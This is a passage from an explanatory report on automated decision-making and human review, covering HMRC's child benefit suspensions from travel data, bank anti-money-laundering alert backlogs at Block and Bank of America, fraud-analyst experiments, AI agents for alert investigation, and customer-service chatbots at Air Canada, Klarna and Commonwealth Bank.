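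In July 2022 the same court ruled four to three that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution's guarantee of due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million to settle the case. The agency had already promised $20.8 million in refunds after its review.

Unemployment agencies have good reason to look for fraud, which drains a fund that employers' taxes support. Michigan paid as much as $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. These losses show how expensive weak checks can be, but they came years after MiDAS stopped issuing findings, so they can't justify what it did. Part of the problem was impostors claiming in other people's names, and a questionnaire about wages would do little to stop them.

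### Child benefit and airline records

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families in the United Kingdom. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, puts total child benefit overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending. HMRC originally estimated that between £10 million and £30 million a year went to people who had left the country. It called the estimate conservative because the figure did not include payments that would have continued into later years.

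HMRC decided to use the Home Office's travel records instead of periodically asking every family to confirm its circumstances. It expected this to affect fewer than 1% of recipients wrongly. Sparing most of the 6.9 million families an unnecessary form is a serious argument for data matching.

The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish on their own where someone lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who booked a flight but never boarded it. The UK does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving.

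HMRC heeded this warning in a 2024 pilot. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. Someone who was still earning a British salary had probably not emigrated, and this check removed 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 others and concluded that 61% of them were ineligible. It predicted a return of £14 for every £1 it spent. The government usually expects at least £3.

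Even with experienced staff and the employment check in place, the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them. HMRC still regarded the pilot as a success and planned to expand it.

### Why HMRC dropped the employment check

When the full exercise began in August 2025, HMRC no longer checked PAYE records before suspending payments. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, said officials had removed the check "to streamline the process at an operational level". According to the National Audit Office, HMRC moved the check to the end of the enquiry because it thought the work too complicated for its temporary staff. It had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, since a company director, for example, can draw a British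 salary while living abroad.

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed to this at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the exercise as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC saved its staff some work at the start of each case, but passed much of it to claimants and then to its own telephone lines, which had handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise by February.

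HMRC also made it harder for many claimants to reply. If the travel records showed a trip to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), the parent received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC had not tested the longer form, which it believes most claimants received.

Another change was accidental. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months covered in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the exercise had started. Some parents had to explain an absence that ended before the child was born.

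HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, and that staff followed guidance in deciding whether to suspend each payment. This human decision offered little protection, because staff who had a record of an outward flight, no record of a return, and guidance to suspend the payment could not tell that the parent was at work in Britain. HMRC's own systems held a record that would have shown this, but the procedure no longer required staff to check it before suspending a payment.

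The mistakes were easy to recognise once a claimant explained them. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who did not board her plane because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Families in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, so the flight data could not record their return. HMRC suspended payments to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were entitled to the money.

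HMRC realised in mid-October that it needed to act. But in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week, and it did not stop opening them until the end of the month. It then restored a simpler PAYE check, let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, and apologised.

### How many families were entitled

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the families as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. About 100 cases were still open. HMRC had therefore suspended payments to roughly three eligible families for every two ineligible ones.

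Other published figures are incomplete or too high. HMRC first reported that 3,600 claimants were still entitled, but this counted only cases it had settled by the end of October. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave a later figure of 17,000 restored payments, which was too high and which HMRC corrected in March. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants but leaves out another 5,327 people whose payments had also stopped before the late PAYE check cleared them.

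If HMRC had checked PAYE records first, those 5,327 people would have kept their payments throughout, but about 9,000 other entitled families might still have lost theirs. The check would probably have protected somewhat more than 5,327, because some parents with jobs had already proved their eligibility in other ways before HMRC ran it. Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC could not fully separate the two groups. But PAYE does not cover self-employed parents, and it can't show that a parent without a job is in the country. Restoring the check was necessary, but HMRC's practice of suspending payments before asking any questions probably did more harm than the missing check.

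The totals are also uncertain. Once HMRC accepted confirmation by telephone without documents, some families that had left may have kept their benefit. HMRC believes this explains why it found a smaller share of claimants ineligible than in the pilot. It also ended the claims of people who did not reply, so the families it counted as ineligible may include some that were eligible. That count rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, presumably because the deadlines for replying had passed. It has since fallen to 9,300 as claimants asked for reconsideration and sent more evidence. Marks's figures do not separate people who were shown to have moved abroad from people who had not answered.

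HMRC's internal auditors concluded in December 2025 that the exercise had concentrated on detecting fraud and had not considered claimants enough. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called the removal of the check a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The National Audit Office reached a similar view in June 2026, but urged HMRC to keep using data against fraud, and Marks has accepted all its recommendations. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. In July the National Audit Office again qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts, partly because of fraud and error in child benefit, which its *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) still puts at £270 million.

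### Asking before stopping the money

HMRC started again in March 2026. Staff now check PAYE records first, and the travel data also cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes families from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. Everyone else now has a month to reply before payments stop, and another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim.

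HMRC had defended immediate suspension by pointing to the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot. But delaying suspension by a month would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates as the savings from the first rollout. An average family with 1.7 children receives about £40 a week at 2026 rates, or roughly £170 a month. Paying all 9,300 ineligible families for an extra month would therefore have cost about £1.6 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. Each month of suspension would have left the 14,400 entitled families without about £2.5 million in total.

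The new procedure still lets HMRC end a claim when nobody replies. This is partly reasonable, because a family that has emigrated is less likely to answer a letter sent to its British address. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 flagged families have left the country, and that 90% of them fail to reply, compared with 20% of the others. Then 360 families abroad and 120 in Britain would not reply, so one in four of the families who didn't reply would be entitled to the money. A second letter and a telephone call would reduce that number, and HMRC did make follow-up calls and send texts when it restarted.

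Stopping a regular payment after two unanswered letters is defensible if the family can later recover the missed payments. Michigan's default was much harsher, because it treated ten days without a reply as deliberate dishonesty and imposed a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. Neither case required unusual expertise. Someone needed to look at the payroll dates of the woman with eight weeks of wages before the state fined her, and to find out whether the mother at the departure gate had boarded the plane, or at least ask her, before HMRC stopped her payments.

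By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new procedure and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. That share may well rise, because entitled families tend to answer sooner. In the first rollout, the share found ineligible rose from 8% of cases closed by December to 41% by February. Marks expects the exercise to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office are considering a search over a longer period, this time with safeguards against questioning parents about absences that predate their claim.

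## Bank fraud and money-laundering alerts: the Cash App backlog and analyst experiments

A bank that suspects money laundering has less freedom to question a customer than HMRC had to ask a parent whether she still lived in Britain. American law forbids the bank to tell a customer that it has reported him. Bank staff settle many alerts from records alone. Customers seldom learn of the review, so few people outside the bank have reason to complain when staff fall behind. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, had more than 169,000 alerts waiting by 2020.

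### From alert to report

In a hypothetical example, a seaside café deposits $9,200, $9,400 and $9,100 in cash on three days in July. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and a monitoring rule raises an alert when a customer makes several deposits just below that amount. A first-level analyst sees the deposits, the name of the rule and the customer's stated business. She can close the alert or pass it to an investigator.

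The investigator gathers the customer's identity documents, account history, log-in data and earlier alerts, looks up the other parties to the payments, and records the reasons for the outcome. This work accounts for most of the cost, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). If the café banked similar sums last July, the deposits are probably summer takings. If it banked a third as much last July and now sends the cash to an unrelated company abroad within a day, the investigator will probably recommend filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). In the United States, SARs go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank may also restrict or close the account.

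Banks must report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which concerns Bank of America. These include unusual transactions for which the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts that may justify a report, so the 30 days may not have begun for an alert that nobody has opened.

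Card fraud leaves far less time for review, because a shop's card terminal waits a few seconds at most. Software approves or declines the payment alone, and an analyst can only call the customer or block the card afterwards. For online orders, a shop can hold a doubtful order for some hours before it ships the goods. A money-laundering review may take days and usually concerns payments that have already gone through. Its purpose is to report those payments and prevent further ones, so a delay gives the customer more time to make them.

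### Block's backlog

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) licenses Block to transmit money and deal in virtual currency. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025) describes a backlog of alerts that grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to begin an investigation and 129 days to file a SAR. It filed some SARs more than a year after the alert.

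NYDFS attributed the backlog partly to Block's failure to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alert volume and staffing needs. New monitoring tools also generated more alerts. They may well have detected more crime, but without more analysts they also lengthened the queue. PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures* quotes the department as saying that Block left the backlog "unaddressed for a significant period of time".

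The department concluded that the delays allowed potentially illicit activity to continue. It did not estimate how many of the 169,000 alerts involved illicit activity, so the harm the backlog caused is unknown.

Reviewing alerts faster would not have been enough to solve Block's problem. One SAR in the order covered $1.6 million, which 91 people had moved through 16,811 accounts in 19,518 transactions. That is about $82 per transaction, and an analyst who opened a typical account would have found one or two small payments. The suspicious sign was the average of 185 accounts per person, which an analyst can see only if the system links accounts that share a device, phone number or bank card. Block did not use such links to keep out people it had barred after a SAR, who could open a new restricted account with the same email address or phone.

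NYDFS also criticised Block's thresholds for Bitcoin transfers. Using data from one of its suppliers, Block raised an alert only if more than 1% of the receiving wallet's exposure was to terrorism-connected wallets, and blocked the transfer automatically only if that share exceeded 10%. The department pointed out that sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to justify either threshold. Lower thresholds would have produced more alerts for a team that already had a backlog.

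Block agreed to pay a $40 million penalty, which also covers failures in cybersecurity and consumer disclosures. For at least twelve months, it had to hire an independent monitor whose tasks include assessing whether its new measures would prevent another backlog. NYDFS credited the company with hiring more compliance staff and spending heavily to clear the old alerts. In a separate settlement, 48 state regulators imposed an $80 million penalty, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*.

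### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

A result from queueing theory called Little's law relates the size of a backlog to the delay it causes:

L = λW

L is the average number of cases waiting, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive each day, and W is the average wait in days. The law holds for any queue that has stopped growing, whatever order the staff take the cases in.

Suppose a payment company receives 1,000 alerts each working day and its analysts can clear 900. The queue grows by 100 a day and reaches 50,000 after two years of 250 working days each. If the company then hires enough analysts to clear 1,000 a day, the queue stops growing, but the average wait holds at 50 working days, or ten weeks. If it hires enough to clear 1,100 a day, it will still need another two years to empty the queue.

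Ten weeks was also the average delay at Block before an investigation began. NYDFS does not give Block's daily number of alerts, but the shortfall can be roughly estimated from the growth of the backlog. If the backlog rose by 151,000 over two years, Block fell behind by about 300 alerts per working day. An analyst who spends 14 minutes on each alert clears 30 in a seven-hour day, so Block would have been short of about ten analysts, or twenty if most of the growth came in a single year. Block, which had revenue of $21.91 billion in 2023, could easily have afforded them. A daily gap of this size is easy to overlook until the delay reaches months.

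By then, a manager with 50,000 old alerts can spend two years working through them or close them all in an afternoon. If 8% of the alerts are real cases, as in the opening section's example, closing them unread would dismiss about 4,000 real cases. Appeals wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because money launderers won't contest a closed alert the way some patients contest a denied insurance claim. Reading the riskiest alerts first would be more defensible, provided that the score used to rank them is reliable. NYDFS does not accuse Block of closing alerts in bulk.

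### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

A bank can also keep its queue short by sending fewer alerts to investigators. Bank of America's monitoring system, Event Processor, assigned points to each alert and generally opened a case only when a customer's alerts totalled at least 20 points within 13 months. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the enforcement action, reports that the bank originally set this threshold by judgement and kept it until December 2023.

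The bank's own tests showed that the threshold was too high. Among groups of alerts that scored just below 20, 38% to 45% warranted a SAR. Part of the reason was that some high-risk factors earned only one point. Even so, the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, aiming for "case load reduction", and accepted some loss of SARs as "permissible". In 2023, its head of financial crimes had a manager repeat a test that had produced unfavourable results, and the conclusion from the second test was that the system was working as intended.

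When the bank finally lowered the threshold and reviewed old activity, it found nearly 8,900 SARs that it should have filed, involving almost $4 billion. It projected that it would need about 750 more staff. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the expected increase at about 16,000 investigations a month, work that the old threshold had kept out of the queue. That increase is roughly 21 investigations a month per new employee, or one each working day, so a full investigation takes far longer than a first look at an alert.

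A high threshold did not prevent a backlog either. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator by 2024. In December 2024 the OCC, which supervises national banks, faulted the thresholds and the lack of staff for investigations. The bank has since admitted the facts in FinCEN's order, and in October 2026 the regulators announced penalties of more than $1.2 billion.

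Crowley and Priamursky describe another way the bank avoided work. If an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. This spares analysts from examining the same harmless payment every month. But if the analyst was wrong, perhaps because she was in a hurry, the system keeps releasing matching payments without a review that might catch her mistake.

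### Experiments with fraud analysts

Some systems list the inputs that did most to raise or lower a fraud score, because an analyst can't tell from a score of 0.87 alone why a payment looks suspicious. Methods for calculating these explanations include LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. LIME changes the transaction slightly many times, records how the score moves, and fits a simple formula to the results. TreeSHAP divides the score among the inputs by averaging what each one adds over every order in which the model could consider them. TreeInterpreter follows the transaction through the model's decision trees and credits each input with the change in the prediction at the branches that test it.

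Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested all three with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and the model that the analysts' own system used. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation too. They were most accurate but slowest with the data alone. With the score, they worked faster and made more mistakes. Adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

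Automation bias could explain this pattern, but so could haste, since people who decide faster tend to make more mistakes. The extra information came in the later stages, so the analysts may also have become quicker with practice. Because only three analysts took part, the experiment can't show much about how others would behave, however many transactions the three reviewed.

The sample was also unlike an ordinary queue, because half of its transactions were fraudulent. If an analyst recognises 80% of frauds and wrongly refuses 20% of honest payments, 80% of the payments she refuses in such a sample are fraudulent. The share would be 27% in the opening section's queue, where 8.3% of alerts were fraud, even though her accuracy would still be 80%. Accuracy also gives a mistake on a $20 order the same weight as one on a $2,000 order.

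*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), by Amarasinghe and colleagues, including some of the original researchers, describes a follow-up that was closer to the analysts' normal work. The researchers again used three professional analysts and the same three explanation methods, which they compared with the data alone and with the data plus the score. This time they found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. They concluded that seemingly trivial choices in experimental design can produce misleading results.

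The second experiment had only three analysts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it removes most of the support for the idea that explanations make hurried reviewers more accurate. All of these methods are also limited to explaining the inputs the model used. For the man paying his roofer in the opening section, an explanation could mention the insurer's payment for storm damage only if that payment was one of those inputs.

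### Learning to defer

Explanations are meant to improve the analyst's judgement on the cases she receives. A method called learning to defer instead assigns each case to either the model or a particular analyst. It estimates how likely each of them is to get the case wrong and what the mistake would cost, then assigns the cases to minimise the total expected cost.

Let cᵢⱼ be the expected cost of errors if decider j handles case i, where j is either the model or one of the analysts. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if the system assigns case i to decider j, and 0 otherwise. Analyst j can handle at most Kⱼ cases, while the model has no limit. The system then has to

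minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every case i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for every analyst j.

The first condition gives each case exactly one decider, and the second keeps every analyst within her capacity.

Suppose three payments can each be decided by the model or by one of two analysts, Ana and Ben, who each have time for one case. Payment B is for $1,000 and has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The model would let it through, at an expected cost of $50. Ana would miss this kind of fraud one time in five, which reduces the expected cost to $10. Ben would miss it nine times in ten, which reduces it only to $45. These figures leave out the cost of refusing an honest payment. The table gives invented costs for all three payments.

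| Expected cost of errors | Model | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A | $60 | $10 | $15 |
| Payment B | $50 | $10 | $45 |
| Payment C | $8 | $4 | $6 |

Ana is the best choice for every payment, but she can take only one. If she takes A because it comes first, Ben gets B, the model decides C, and the total expected cost is $63. If Ben takes A and Ana takes B, the total falls to $33, even though Ben is slightly worse than Ana at A. An ordinary queue assigns the next case to whoever is free, so it would miss this saving. A rule that gave the best analyst the case where the model's expected cost is highest would miss it too.

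Traditional methods ignored the limits on analysts' time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) accounts for them, and estimates each analyst's errors without needing every analyst to have judged every past case. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine analysts, its method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But software generated these analysts' decisions. Real analysts get tired, and they may change how they work once they know the system sends them only certain kinds of case.

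The method also depends on knowing which past decisions were wrong. With card fraud, the bank usually finds out when the customer disputes a payment. With money laundering, it may never learn whether an alert that an analyst closed was a real case, so it has little evidence for estimating her errors. Better assignment also doesn't add capacity, so at a company as far behind as Block was, the system would have to leave most cases to the model.

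### AI agents that investigate alerts

In 2026, banks began to announce AI agents that do much of an analyst's work, including retrieving records from several systems, assessing them and writing up the findings. The banks differ in how much they leave to a person.

Starling, a British bank, has gone furthest in automating these decisions. Its AI agent receives an alert, investigates it, records the reasoning and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers notes that Starling has not disclosed how far people review these decisions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank around €34 million in 2024 because its controls had failed to keep up with its growth.

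The banking software company FIS sells an anti-money-laundering agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models and only makes recommendations. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports that an analyst must confirm before any case closes, and that each statement in the agent's summary links to its source. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, projects that the agent will cut the time for first-level reviews by more than 90% and for full investigations by about 98%, but the bank has not yet measured either saving in live use.

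If an investigation now takes a seven-hour working day, a 98% saving would leave about eight minutes. A ten-minute first-level review would fall to less than a minute. In the same article, FIS cites research that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. An agent that did only that work would save about half the time. To save 98%, it would also have to do most of the analysis, leaving the person who confirms the result very little time to check it.

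Other estimates are closer to half. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The consultancy McKinsey expects savings of 30% to 50%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, and says people should still assess the findings and take responsibility for the decisions. Hans-Georg Beyer of Commerzbank says that "all judgments remain with our team". These figures come from companies that sell, advise on or use the technology, but savings of this size are compatible with an analyst still reading the evidence.

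McKinsey also says that reports written by agents were more complete than analysts' when it compared both with a checklist. A report can include every required heading and still reach the wrong conclusion, for example because it misses the connection between two accounts.

The case for these agents is nevertheless strong, because the alternative is often a long queue. An agent that took 17 seconds per alert could have worked through Block's 169,000 alerts in about 33 days, even handling them one at a time. It could also look at a customer's whole history, which an analyst with a few minutes can't do. But an agent may make the same mistake throughout the bank, while an analyst's blind spot affects only the alerts she handles. Wrongly closed alerts may also draw no complaints, whereas some of the people MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud did complain.

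American regulators have addressed the risks of automated monitoring in their action against Bank of America, although Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI. FinCEN's order requires the bank to keep its technology under appropriate oversight and to hire a consultant to assess whether the technology is effective. Legal 500 quotes the Treasury's warning that banks cannot ignore red flags "under the guise of innovation or otherwise". Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) reports that state bank supervisors have also published a framework for supervising AI.

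Before letting an agent close alerts, a bank could test it on old ones, as Nevada did with its appeals. The bank could then count the alerts that the agent would have closed but that had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Investigators may also have missed some cases, so the bank would need to review the full files for a sample of the alerts the agent closed. Starling has not published its false-positive rate or the number of alerts its agent handles.

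## Customer service escalation: Air Canada, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In customer service, unlike money-laundering review, the person affected usually knows that something is wrong and contacts the company. But software now answers many chats and calls first, and it controls whether the customer reaches anyone who can fix the problem. Companies often judge this software by the share of contacts it closes without staff, which can include customers whose problems were not solved.

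### How software decides to bring in a person

The software first identifies what the customer wants, a step called intent classification. A model compares the message with the company's list of topics and assigns each one a probability. Suppose a bank customer writes, "You took my loan payment twice and now my rent has bounced." The model might assign 55% to "duplicate payment", 30% to "missed payment" and the rest to other topics. If the bank requires 70% confidence for an automatic answer, the software sends a clarifying question or transfers the customer to a person.

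A higher confidence threshold sends more customers to staff, which costs more, and it protects only against misunderstanding a message's topic. Even if a message has a 99% chance of being about a refund, it may contain a fact that the refund rule doesn't cover, or the company's prepared answer may be wrong.

Service desks therefore also use other triggers. Certain keywords, such as "fraud" or "solicitor", can send a customer straight to a person. A keyword list that includes "died" will flag "my phone died" and miss "my husband isn't here any more", though a language model that reads the whole message should do better. A third contact about the same bill in a week suggests that the earlier answers failed, but the software has to recognise Tuesday's caller and Friday's chat user as the same person. Many desks also limit how often the software can try before it must transfer the customer, and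 how often staff can pass the customer to another department. A cap on the share of conversations that the software may transfer undermines all these triggers by keeping customers away from staff even when a trigger has fired.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, combines several of these methods. According to Microsoft, which built the system with the bank, a central program interprets each request and chooses who or what should respond. Conversational AI answers simple questions, another tool retrieves information from the bank's public pages, and fraud disputes follow a fixed series of steps. Sensitive conversations go to a human specialist. Rachel Round, who leads the bank's self-service teams, says the bank expects a person to be involved when "a customer's language indicates vulnerability".

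This works best for customers who sound vulnerable. The woman in the opening section who runs a dialysis machine at home might mention it calmly in the fourth paragraph of a letter about her bill. Software that looks for distress could miss her, but it would probably catch her if it were also instructed to look for mentions of medical equipment.

### When giving up counts as a success

A company can tell when a customer service conversation has ended but often can't tell why. If it counts every conversation that ends without a transfer as resolved, it treats a customer who closed the window in frustration the same as one who got a refund.

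Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company through its chatbot, and the company later moves the "speak to a person" button to a page that few of them find. The table gives invented figures from before and after the move.

| What happens to 1,000 customers | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 550 | 550 |
| Customer reaches a person through the chat | 200 | 100 |
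| Customer leaves and contacts the company again | 100 | 100 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 250 |
| Reported as resolved without staff | 80% | 90% |

The reported rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the chatbot solves no more problems and another 100 customers give up. A manager could therefore meet a target for this rate by making the service worse.

Counting a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back within a week is an improvement. It would lower the two rates to 70% and 80%, but the second arrangement would still look better. To find the customers who gave up, the company would have to call a sample of customers or check their accounts to see whether the refund they asked about ever arrived. Satisfaction surveys are less useful because customers who leave mid-chat are unlikely to fill them in.

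### Air Canada's refund rule

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

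British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute, and its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is the fullest account of it. According to the decision, Moffatt also telephoned the airline on the first day, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for that rate after the trip, so the employee probably had no chance to correct the chatbot during this call.

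A confidence threshold would probably not have helped either, because the chatbot identified the topic correctly and linked to the right page but gave the wrong rule. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model generated the rule or an employee wrote it into a prepared answer.

It was Moffatt who noticed the conflict, after employees said that the airline did not accept late applications. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the difference. It later said it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

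Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024, fifteen months after the first application, he ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

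The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) considers the ruling incremental, since earlier law already dealt with liability for tools that people had programmed in advance. Business Law Today points out that the ruling is not a court decision. Other judges are therefore free to depart from it, and in 2026 its influence still depends on whether its reasoning persuades them.

### What the person receives and what they can change

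When software hands a conversation to an employee, it may pass on a category, a summary or the whole transcript. An employee who gets only a category, such as "refunds", has to ask the customer to explain the problem again. A summary saves time but can leave out the decisive fact, as in the burst-pipe claim. A transcript includes everything the customer and the software wrote, but a busy employee may not read it. Commonwealth Bank's system passes on what Microsoft calls the full context of the interaction, and an AI assistant also gives the employee a summary and suggests replies.

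The transcript matters most when the software has made the mistake. An employee who received the summary "customer requests bereavement fare after travel" would look up the policy and correctly conclude that it doesn't allow this. Only the exact wording of the chatbot's answer shows that the customer had relied on a promise. In Moffatt's case, the airline got this wording from a screenshot the customer had kept. A company that stores its chatbot's replies and shows them to staff wouldn't need customers to keep screenshots.

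Air Canada's representative had the evidence and agreed that the chatbot had misled Moffatt, but lacked either the authority to pay or the willingness to use it. An employee who handles exceptions needs permission to depart from the usual rule and access to the system that issues the refund or cancels the penalty. For the woman on dialysis, the employee would need the power to stop the disconnection at once, because an answer from another department within five working days could come too late.

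An agent who can only apply the same script as the chatbot adds no oversight. If a chatbot refuses a refund because the booking is marked "travel completed", and an agent then checks the same field against the same rule, the customer gets the same answer. The second refusal may even do harm, because a manager who sees that a person reviewed the case may decide not to look again. HMRC's staff were in a similar position to this agent when they followed guidance to suspend child benefit without looking at the employment records.

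Companies have good reasons to limit what front-line staff can give away. Some customers lie, screenshots are easy to fake, and an agent who can waive any rule may reward whoever argues longest. A company can manage these risks by letting agents pay up to a fixed sum when its own chat log confirms what the customer says, and by having a supervisor check a sample of the payments. Agents also need a way to report wrong answers from a chatbot. Air Canada's representative reported one, but correcting a chatbot helps only future customers. The airline could have searched its logs for earlier customers who had received the same answer.

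### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, introduced a customer service assistant powered by OpenAI's models in early 2024. After one month it announced results that other companies have quoted ever since. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, a reprint of the press release, says the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also says that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, that they were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million.

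Each of the 700 agents would have had to handle about 3,300 conversations a month. At 160 working hours a month, that leaves just under three minutes per conversation, far less than the 11 minutes customers used to need. Agents could still have managed this if they handled about four chats at a time, or if much of the 11 minutes was waiting. If it was mostly waiting, the assistant saved customers a good deal of time simply by answering at once.

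The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these results, because customers who get a wrong answer tend to come back. But customers who give up don't come back either, so the fall could reflect better answers or more customers giving up. Klarna also measured all of these results itself, over a single month. The assistant still left a third of the chats, about 1.15 million a month, to people.

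By December 2024 Klarna had stopped hiring, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was promising employees that their pay would rise faster as AI made the company more efficient (Fortune, 2024). Five months later he acknowledged that Klarna had gone "too far" in automating customer service and said it would hire human agents again, according to Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

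Klarna's published figures did not show the problem. An outsider who saw only the satisfaction scores and the time per chat would have expected the company to automate more. Comparing the conversations that went badly would have been more informative, for example by measuring the share of disputed charges that the assistant and human agents each settled correctly.

Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company brought back people while the software's workload grew, which makes sense if software suits most requests and people are needed for a minority of difficult ones. The Paypers' *Klarna launches AI assistant for shopping* describes a newer product, separate from the service desk, that is live with a small group of early users. It can buy goods and handle returns, but customers make the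 final decision.

Independent evidence of better service comes from a different use of AI, in which software advises a human agent. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times, so agents who had it could be compared with those who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and customers became less likely to ask for a manager.

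Less experienced agents became faster and better. The most experienced agents gained a little speed, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This matters for escalation because a company would normally send its hardest cases to these agents. The study is good evidence that AI can improve ordinary service when a person stays in the conversation. It doesn't cover chatbots that work alone or what happens to rare exceptions.

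### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

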